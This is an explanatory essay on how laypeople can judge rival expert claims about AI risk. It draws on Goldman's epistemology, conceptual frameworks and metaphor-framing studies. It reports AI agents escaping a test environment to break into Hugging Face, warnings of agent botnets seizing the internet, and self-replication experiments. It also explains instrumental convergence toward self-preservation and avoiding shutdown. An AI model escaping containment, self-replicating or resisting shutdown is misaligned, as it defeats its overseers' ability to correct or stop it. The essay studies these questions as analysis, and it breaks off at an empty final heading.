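# How non-specialists can judge competing expert claims about AI risk

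## The problem of choosing between experts who disagree

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others with comparable training find this far-fetched. Most people who hear both views are non-specialists, who lack the training to check technical claims about AI directly. They still need some opinion, because they vote on the matter, work with the technology and plan their lives around what they expect of it. Philosophers have long studied how people in this position can reasonably decide whom to believe, mostly with doctors, scientists and courtroom witnesses in mind.

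The warnings concern two types of harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses AI to do damage, for instance to design a weapon or break into computers. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. The sharpest disagreements are about loss of control, and especially about "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Alignment is researchers' term for making an AI system's behaviour match the goals and values of the people responsible for it.

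### Four disagreements from autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His post drew millions of views within a day, according to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. Other warnings and rebuttals followed within the week. The Guardian published several of the claims alongside replies from specialists. Articles elsewhere summarized the exchange, including udn's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* in Taiwan and Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) in Russian.

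Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. People in the field call such a figure p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf replied that claims of this type are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, according to the institute's *safety first puts anthropic ahead in game of ai spin*. She did not offer a lower number, so a reader cannot average her view with Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, is hard to assign to either side. He called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable"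 on British television, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, yet Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as calling anyone's estimate of this kind "a wild guess", shortly after giving his own as 10–20%.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of his "worry" that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) "could be capable of" taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing AI sceptic, advised treating this warning with strong scepticism. He granted that the worry deserves some attention, but thought it absurd to call the whole internet vulnerable and could not see how a takeover would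 happen without gross negligence by the laboratories. He pointed to an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, could break into only small and weakly defended systems on its own. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also reported doubts among security experts.

Computer scientists gave the engineering reasons in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet has "no central switch to flip" because it runs on millions of routers from different makers with different operating systems. John Thickstun of Cornell adds that the agents would need scarce chips, and human help to get them. But Moshe Vardi of Rice University says an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", so a good part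 of Amodei's worry remains even if his headline claim is wrong. Anthropic followed up in October with experiments meant to show how self-copying AI could overcome the shortage of computing power. Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* records the same split as before. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected exaggeration, a computer scientist in Denver was worried, and an analyst at Georgetown University said that nobody yet knows how likely such an event is.

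A third disagreement is about a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind an independent report on the break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Niels Rogge, an engineer who has worked at Hugging Face, attributed the break-in to poor human supervision and an extraordinary amount of computing power, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets. Both have close ties to the case, and neither denies that the break-in happened.

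The fourth is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at improving AI and progress runs ahead of human oversight. Many of those who fear loss of control expect this to happen. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, says he gives credence to the scenario but admits to "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says in the same article that he has yet to see a compelling argument for how it could happen, since chips and good data limit what the models can become. Newport says in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible.

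These disagreements are of different kinds. Amodei and Marcus disagree about what software will be able to do by a specific date. Khlaaf rejects the whole type of statement that Hubinger made. Cotra and Rogge explain the same event differently, and Slattery and Das are assessing a process that nobody has seen completed. Counting each of these people as simply for or against "AI doom" leaves out most of what they said.

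### More than two camps

Sorting people into believers and sceptics also fails because the debate has more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes many competing voices and ideologies. The picture at its head shows six people who would not divide neatly into two camps: Amodei, Hinton, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, the researcher Fei-Fei Li, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Steve Bannon.

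Marcus is a good example of why it is difficult to choose between experts who disagree. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (2025), he recalled having thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely" and catastrophe likely, with bad actors as his main fear, then explained why Elon Musk's conduct had made him more worried. Das doubts that AI will escape human control but sees "a real risk" that it helps malicious people do harm on an unprecedented scale. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but still hold that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Others, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, object mainly that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away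 from data centres and AI weapons.

The camps do not share a vocabulary. In an older overview of the debate, the security writer Schneier noted that one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics or integrity, and others in terms of security or economics. So a layperson who asks who is right is often comparing answers to different questions. For example, Lennard could be right about present harms and Hubinger about future ones.

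### Why a layperson has to rely on others

Reading more articles helps less than one might hope. To check Amodei's warning directly, a person would need to know how internet routing fails, how much computing power an AI model needs to run, and how well it can break into a defended network. Each of these subjects takes years to learn properly. The philosopher John Hardwig used the term "epistemic dependence" for this general condition, in which people believe many things for which only someone else has the reasons. Specialists are also in this position outside their own field. Marcus, a professor who has worked on AI for decades, discussed the botnet claim with two colleagues and relied on a government institute's evaluation.

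Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks this goes too far. In *Experts* (2001), the paper that gave the problem its usual modern form, he concedes that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argues that the novice may have other kinds of reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. Goldman gives the example of a driver who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears somebody describe the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. If he then opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is blindfolded, he loses that reason, even though he has learned nothing about the cars.

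Some philosophers, among them Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, defend a version of the view that a layperson can trust any speaker unless something counts against doing so. Goldman replies that this default does not help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can accept two statements they see are incompatible. The layperson needs a reason to favour one expert over the other.

In what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem, a novice hears conflicting answers from two people who both claim expertise. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the answers by them, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asks whether he can be justified in trusting one person more than the other while remaining a novice. A scientist judging a colleague has an easier task because she can compare the colleague's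 opinions with her own. The novice is more like a juror who did not see the crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise and which a novice cannot check from personal knowledge, from exoteric statements, which a novice can check. How much computing power a self-copying AI model would need is esoteric for nearly everyone. A novice can check that Khlaaf once worked at OpenAI, or that Amodei named a period of 6 to 12 months, so those statements are exoteric. Some esoteric statements contain unfamiliar words, which a glossary can partly help with. Others, such as "AI could kill all humans", are easy to understand, but a novice still cannot judge whether they are true. That claim's plain wording may be why so many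 people feel able to take a side on it.

A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today could only guess whether it is true, but people in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. Amodei's warning is partly like this. Everybody will know if a botnet has seized the internet by September 2027. If none has, it will be less clear whether he was right, because he wrote that a swarm "could be capable of" it, and outsiders may see no trace of a capability that nobody uses.

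Second-hand accounts tend to lose the exact wording of a forecast, which matters here. The Irish Times column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether there was still any point in investing in a pension, and attributed a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to an Anthropic "whistleblower". That seems to combine Coxon's date, to which he attached no probability, with Hubinger's probability, which covered ten years. A layperson who took the pension question seriously would have been relying on a forecast that neither of them had made.

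### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a novice might use to decide between two experts. He does not claim that the list is complete.

- The arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's are evidence, provided that they reach the novice in some detail.
- Agreement from other experts can favour one side, to the extent that those others did not simply copy their opinion from someone the novice has already counted.
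- Appraisals by third parties who are able to judge an expert's competence can help, and Goldman includes degrees, accreditations and work experience among them.
- Interests and biases can lower an expert's credibility, whether they lead her to lie or merely bend her judgement while she remains sincere.
- A track record shows how often an expert was right on earlier questions whose answers the novice can by now check, and Goldman thinks that this may be the best source of the five.

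The list includes evidence for two ways of judging a claim. In direct assessment, a person examines the arguments and evidence for the claim, asking whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. In indirect assessment, the person judges the claim by the reliability of those who make it. Agreement, appraisals, interests and track records are used for indirect assessment, while arguments can be used for either. A reader who understands Misra's point about the variety of routers, and can confirm that it is true and relevant, is assessing the botnet claim directly. A reader who cannot follow the point may still notice that one side answers every objection while the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that speed and polish in debate are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and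 coached witnesses have both without knowing more.

Assessing the experts' arguments directly is probably the better method when a layperson can do it, but on most technical points they can't do it for long. One expert's argument soon depends on a premise that only specialists can evaluate, the other expert disputes that premise, and the layperson again has to ask which of the two is more reliable.

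### How much a piece of evidence should count

Both kinds of assessment produce evidence of varying strength, and there is a simple way to express the strength. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It works on odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance for against four chances against. To take account of new evidence, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

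new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody wants to buy a used car of a model in which one gearbox in five is faulty. Before any inspection, the odds of a fault are 1 to 4. A mechanic examines the car and reports a fault. This mechanic finds 80% of the faulty gearboxes he sees and wrongly reports a fault in 10% of the sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives new odds of 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the probability of a fault rises from 20% to about 67%.

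Now suppose the mechanic works for a garage that sells gearbox repairs. He still reports 80% of the real faults, but he also wrongly reports faults in 40% of the sound gearboxes. His ratio is only 2, the new odds are 2 to 4, and the probability is about 33%. His report still deserves some weight, but far less. If he reported a fault in every car whatever its condition, the ratio would be 1, and the buyer would learn nothing from the inspection.

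Goldman applies the same arithmetic to testimony, treating the expert's belief as evidence. The strength of Hubinger's warning as evidence depends on how much more probable it would be if AI were that dangerous than if it weren't. If most people who choose to work on alignment were already alarmed, many of them would issue such warnings in either case, and the ratio of the two probabilities is not far above 1. A dismissal is similarly weak evidence when it comes from a critic who has dismissed every previous warning. An expert's statement changes the odds most when he would have been unlikely to make it if it were false, for example when a habitual sceptic concedes a danger.

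The disagreement between Cotra and Rogge is also clearer in these terms. They differ over how probable the Hugging Face break-in would have been if AI were not on a path to escaping control. Rogge thinks careless supervision and vast computing power are enough to produce such an incident, so it is weak evidence of a future takeover. Cotra evidently thinks it is strong evidence. Unlike the buyer with the mechanic, neither can calculate the percentages from a few hundred earlier cases. For AI risk, the likelihood ratio is mostly a way to check one's reasoning, and any precise value given for it deserves suspicion.

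### Why AI risk is harder than medicine or climate

Laypeople also face rival experts in medicine and climate science, but they have more evidence for judging those claims. Treatments have records of whether patients recovered, and climate scientists can compare older projections with decades of measured temperatures. Dawn News' *کیا اے آئی کورونا جیسا مہلک وائرس تحلیق کرسکتا ہے* makes a similar comparison between AI and other disasters. Disease specialists agree that pandemics are a real threat and astronomers agree that an asteroid could strike, but a decade of loud argument has not produced such agreement about AI. The article contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who has said that he loses sleep over the future, with Yann LeCun, who regards speculation about existential risk as worthless. They are close colleagues and both among the most cited scientists in the world, so laypeople cannot use the usual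 marks of standing to choose between them.

Experts disagree partly because no AI system has ever taken control away from humanity, whereas pandemics and asteroid strikes have happened before. Nobody can calculate a frequency from zero cases, and the absence of cases is weak reassurance when the systems in question do not exist yet. Axios reports predictions ranging from a 99.99% chance of doom, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to LeCun's view that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, writes that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless".

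Experts also get little feedback on their forecasts about AI risk. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether she was right and improves with practice, but people who forecast the effects of superintelligence have had no such practice. They do have a series of smaller incidents to study, but according to ABC News, the autonomous attacks disclosed in 2026 all arose in tests for which developers had deliberately removed safeguards, so it is difficult to infer from them what would happen in ordinary use. Alarmed and calm readers can both find support in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous.

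People also disagree about who the experts on AI are, whereas patients rarely have to ask whether cardiologists are the right people to consult about hearts. Much of the coverage in September assumed that the people who make the technology know best, and Prospect quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. If he is right, a layperson should trust Hubinger less because of his work in the industry, which others treat as a reason to trust him more. Counting expert opinions doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose which experts to count. Three of the five experts in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues,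 2025) said no, but a different five could easily have reversed the count.

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and has the skill to answer new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Many people are experts in the weaker sense on whether superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Which of them are experts in the strong sense depends on the true answer, which is what the layperson consulted them to find out.

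## What conceptual frameworks do when experts explain AI risk

Cotra and Rogge disagreed about the Hugging Face break-in partly because they started from different ideas of what had broken in. Rogge thought it was badly supervised software, while Cotra thought it was something well on the way to being able to take over. Each was using a conceptual framework, a small set of linked ideas about what kind of thing AI is, how it could cause harm, and what people should therefore do.

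A framework has three parts. The category places AI among familiar things, such as tools or animals. The mechanism is a causal story that leads from the category to harm or safety. The remedy is the policy that seems to follow. For example, a mayor who calls crime a beast implies a category (crime is a predator), a mechanism (it attacks people) and a remedy (somebody should hunt it down and cage it). She has offered no evidence for these claims, though she may still be right.

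### Tools and agents

People who see AI as a controllable tool group it with spreadsheets and chess programs. A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, so on this view harm comes from malicious or careless users and from makers who sell faulty products. They would hold those users and makers accountable through licences, liability and product standards. Everyday experience is the best support for this view. AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about AI risk, notes that people "do not generally seem to become disempowered by possession of software" far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. For example, drivers still decide where to go when a navigation program picks every turn.

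AI Impacts also sets out a "catastrophic tools" argument, in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe even as a tool that does only what its user asks. According to this argument, some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI would speed up their development and put them within reach of more people. The main replies are that people may develop such a technology and never use it, and that one deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon.

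The agent framework groups AI systems with things that "autonomously pursue goals", in AI Impacts' wording. The argument starts from the prediction that people will build such systems but fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. Because developers want competent systems, the agents will be good at getting what they pursue, including the power they need to get it. The AI systems will then direct the future, at human expense.

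Much of this argument's force comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Suppose one system aims to shorten hospital waiting lists and another aims to prove theorems. Both would do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. A sufficiently capable planner therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown under either goal, even without malice, consciousness or a wish to live. The apparent remedy is to solve alignment before building powerful agents, or not to build them.

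AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument. AI systems might not tend to have goals that are bad for people, and greater competence might not outweigh other forms of power. The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals more competently than any one person, so its defenders need to explain why corporations haven't taken over. Another gap is that instrumental convergence describes what would be useful for reaching a goal, but not whether a particular system pursues any goal persistently enough to act on that.

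### "Normal technology" and "grown, not crafted"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a different category, normal technology, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their examples include electricity and the internet, which they call "transformative", so a normal technology can still have large effects. They object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI Normal Technology*, 2025).

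In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan explains AI's effects through diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through society. He separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with them, such as AI code editors. Early adoption and a longer period of adaptation follow. He sees a "big gap between models and products", and points out that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. If he is right, a model with startling test results changes society only after companies have built products with it and people have reorganised their work, and that takes time in which they can notice and fix problems.

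Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. But they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", according to the outline quoted in Jonathan Stephens' *AI as Normal Technology*. Their overarching remedy for catastrophic risks is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, had won them converts, and suggested that these readers might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute it. They also conceded that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to those who hold them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, attributes much of the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing.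 That explanation may well be correct, but it concerns the essay's readers and does not address its argument about diffusion.

The fourth framework, that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, but to make a large language model, engineers start with an enormous set of random numbers and have a computer adjust them repeatedly until the output improves. No person writes the rules that the finished system follows. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's website, says that developers "don't understand the inner workings of the devices they create".

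A bridge builder can calculate from the design how much weight the bridge will bear, but an AI company mostly has to infer a system's future behaviour from its past behaviour. A system more capable than any before it will face situations in which nobody has tested it. Soares adds, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), that there are no retries with superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the book's "default outcome", the one to expect unless something prevents it. Lawfare quotes the book's prediction that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The book's proposed remedy is an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

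AI Impacts also replies that people have often used and improved things they didn't understand, especially biological ones. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Not understanding how something works may make an unwanted result more likely without making it large enough to threaten humanity. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier complains of "premises that aren't fully explained".

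A layperson can accept more than one of the four frameworks. Yudkowsky endorses both "grown, not crafted" and the agent argument, and the first gives a reason to believe the second's weakest-looking step, that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend. Someone could also accept that AI is grown and still share Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that it will spread slowly.

### What a lay audience gains

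Most people could do little with a technical report on AI without some framework. A framework gives them words for what they are discussing and a causal story short enough to remember. Stories seem to persuade professionals too. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that narratives about AI persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did, and appeared to help them learn about the subject quickly. This is useful if the story is accurate, but it also means that a story could persuade a legislator as much as the information needed to check it.

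Frameworks are also useful for the questions they prompt, which a person can ask without accepting the rest:

- Somebody who thinks of AI as a tool will ask who is using it, for what, and who pays if it goes wrong.
- The agent framework leads to questions about what a system does when its task conflicts with an instruction to stop.
- A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor will want to know how many organisations rely on a system for serious work, whatever its test scores are.
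- "Grown, not crafted" suggests asking the developers to explain why their system behaved as it did, and whether they predicted it.

A person who asks only one of these questions will miss things. The break-in at Hugging Face raises at least the questions about supervision, stopping and prediction, and an expert's good answer to one of them doesn't answer the others.

### Hidden premises and double meanings

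A short causal story leaves out steps. "Nobody understands the inner workings" leads to "everyone will die" only if AI systems will become able to overpower humanity, their goals will conflict with human survival, and nobody will notice and correct this in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their conclusion at book length. But someone who hears only the slogan may feel that a well-supported statement about how engineers make AI is enough to establish the conclusion.

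Reassuring frameworks have the same weakness. Calling AI a "normal technology" assumes that it will spread at about the pace of earlier technologies, even if AI itself can help companies adopt it. Calling it a "tool" assumes that the user can stop using it. Both assumptions could be true, but the labels are not evidence for them.

Labels also cause confusion when people use the same word in different senses. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review work they admire, predicts that "normal" will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". A minister who takes the word to mean "unremarkable" might wrongly conclude that AI needs no special attention, although "AI as Normal Technology" is a 15,000-word essay on managing it. "Agent" is at least as ambiguous. Companies use it for a program that carries out long tasks on its own, whereas in the agent argument it means something that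 pursues goals, possibly against its makers' wishes. A company that sells "AI agents" has shown that the first kind exists, but it would need different evidence to show that its products are also the second kind.

STOA (2021), the European Parliament's science and technology panel, observed that the term "AI" can cover anything "from thermostats to 'terminators'", whether or not it exists. Using one word for applications with such different effects can make people seem to disagree more than they do.

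### Working through the species analogy

An analogy can imply that AI shares properties with the thing it is compared to, even when nobody has shown that it does. One example is the "second species" argument, which AI Impacts attributes to Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, among others. According to this argument, humans dominate other animals because we think and coordinate better, so a species with abilities superior to ours would dominate us, and AI will in effect be such a species. The table covers features of the human case one by one.

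| Feature of humans' rise over other animals | The corresponding fact about AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans were better at solving problems | Software beats people at some tasks, and superintelligence would do so at nearly all | In part today, and by definition for superintelligence |
| Humans stored knowledge and passed it on | AI models learn from human writing, and copies of a model share what it has learned | Yes, perhaps more strongly |
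| Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction | Developers adjust systems towards behaviour they want | No, though instrumental convergence could lead to self-preservation by another route |
| Humans fed themselves and reproduced without help from other animals | AI needs chips, electricity and people who supply them | Not at present |
| Other animals did not design humans and could not switch them off | People build AI systems, test them and shut them down | No, unless people lose that ability |
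| Human populations grew over generations | A program can copy itself quickly wherever suitable hardware is free | No, and this difference makes AI more worrying |

The last row shows that finding a difference doesn't always weaken the alarming conclusion. The row about switching off deserves the most attention, because the dispute is about whether people could lose the ability to stop AI, and anyone who describes AI as a new species has assumed an answer.

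The human side of the comparison is also open to doubt. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them communicate and store information. Among other animals, intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than beetles but don't dominate them. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. Still, superior ability has led to dominance at least once, which is enough to make the danger worth investigating but not enough to estimate its probability.

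Yudkowsky and Soares also say where their own comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without understanding its inner workings in detail, so when physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, an outsider could infer that no bomb was close. AI companies make more capable systems every year without such understanding, so an outsider can't infer from disagreement among AI experts that much more capable systems are far off. They then ask readers to imagine physicists who somehow "grow" bombs. This accounts for the lack of understanding, but another difference remains. Everybody agrees that larger explosions are more dangerous, while much of the dispute about AI is over whether greater capability is dangerous in that way.

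### How a metaphor can choose a policy

Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He groups them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). The list keeps growing. The blog Making Science Public (2025) had sorted AI metaphors into types in August 2024, but found about a year later that the metaphors had changed. In May 2026 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi proposed another category in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

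Maas argues that metaphors affect policy at five stages: which technologies people develop, how academics study their effects, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. In an early case, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Computers came to be seen there as "tools to think with", and research moved towards managing large, complex systems. A US defence agency, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 pursuing "machines that think".

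The category used to describe AI often suggests a policy response before anyone has checked whether the category fits. If lawmakers describe AI as a product, product safety law seems the natural choice, but Maas notes that such law fails to address risks during development and fits poorly with harms to fundamental rights. Someone who proposes an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency is tacitly comparing AI to nuclear technology, while a proposal for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, implies a different comparison. Courts also have to choose between comparisons. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics of that description instead compare the software to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which would suggest that training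 is lawful.

Maas is reluctant to call any of the analogies wrong. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he thinks the choice among them depends on which aspects of the technology one cares about or wants to regulate. That seems right for a metaphor as a whole, but the individual claims it implies can be plainly false. For example, a court can ask an engineer whether an image generator stores compressed copies of its training pictures.

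His historical cases also can't show how much difference a metaphor made. Soviet planners had political reasons to reject American ideas, and might have funded the same research under another name. Similarly, ordinary people's attitudes to AI may come before the metaphors they choose for it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors, treats them as a way to reveal attitudes that people find hard to state. Researchers have to assign metaphors at random to separate cause from effect.

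### Experiments on framing

The best-known experiments of this type are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with identical statistics in both versions. When the students were asked what Addison should do, 74% of the suggestions in the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% in the virus group. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

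Changing a single word had nearly the same effect in a second experiment, with 71% against 54%. The difference disappeared when participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, so simple word association probably doesn't explain it. The metaphor also affected what people wanted to learn next. Of those who read about a beast, 40% chose to investigate the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who read about a virus. The metaphor had no such effect when it came in the last sentence of the report. If the same holds for AI, the first person to tell an audience what AI is has an advantage over the second.

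*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated the list version and added a neutral text, "crime is a problem", for comparison. Two of its four experiments also recorded people's preferences before they read the text. The experiments tested 253 people in the Netherlands and groups of 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any group. Reading about crime did change people's preferences, whatever the wording. In the first American group, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement). The three smaller experiments would probably have missed a small effect of metaphor, but the fourth was large enough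 to detect one.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, blamed the way Steen's team had classified one answer, neighbourhood watch programmes. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) showed that people had regarded these programmes as mildly enforcement-oriented in 2011 but as closer to social reform in 2014. After Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer and combined Steen's largest experiment with new data of their own, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. The result is fragile, because under the old classification the difference in the combined data ran the other way.

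Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed option. In it, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. The effect size (Cohen's w) was 0.09, compared with the 0.17 and 0.15 they reported for their 2013 experiments, and 0.1 conventionally counts as small. In 2011 they had called the effect of metaphor larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this 2015 experiment the parties differed by about 22 percentage points and the metaphor groups by fewer than 8. Metaphors probably shift opinions about crime a little under some conditions, but much less than the first experiments suggested.

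Researchers have since run similar tests with AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, either with or without wording that likens AI to a person. For instance, some read that nobody fully understands "how they think", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared changes in opinion on thirteen measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve measures and was inconclusive on the other.

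A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here compare how likely the data are if the text had an effect with how likely they are if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for readers taking a less favourable view of AI's impact on society, and about 37 for their becoming less confident in safety testing. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, but are a poor guide to how much they changed. The result on safety testing is also less secure because people answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more convinced that humans would lose control of AI.

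Wording may matter more for blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital. One version described the program as an agent that "made an error", while the other described it as an instrument of the company. Average blame for the AI was almost identical, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. But in a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, less experienced students blamed the program more when the text described it as an agent. The same model estimated less blame for the company in that version, although the company's raw average was slightly higher there, at 72.1 against 69.3. The sample was small, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

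Hou and colleagues changed the vocabulary but not the content, so their result doesn't rule out an effect from a complete framework, with its mechanism and remedy. The content of an explanation may well matter more than its style. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate social issues, tested explanations of AI as part of research with 8,255 US adults. Its *Methods Supplement* (2026) reports that the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Only 21% of the participants in that test said their understanding of AI had changed.

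## Why a persuasive framework can be poorly supported

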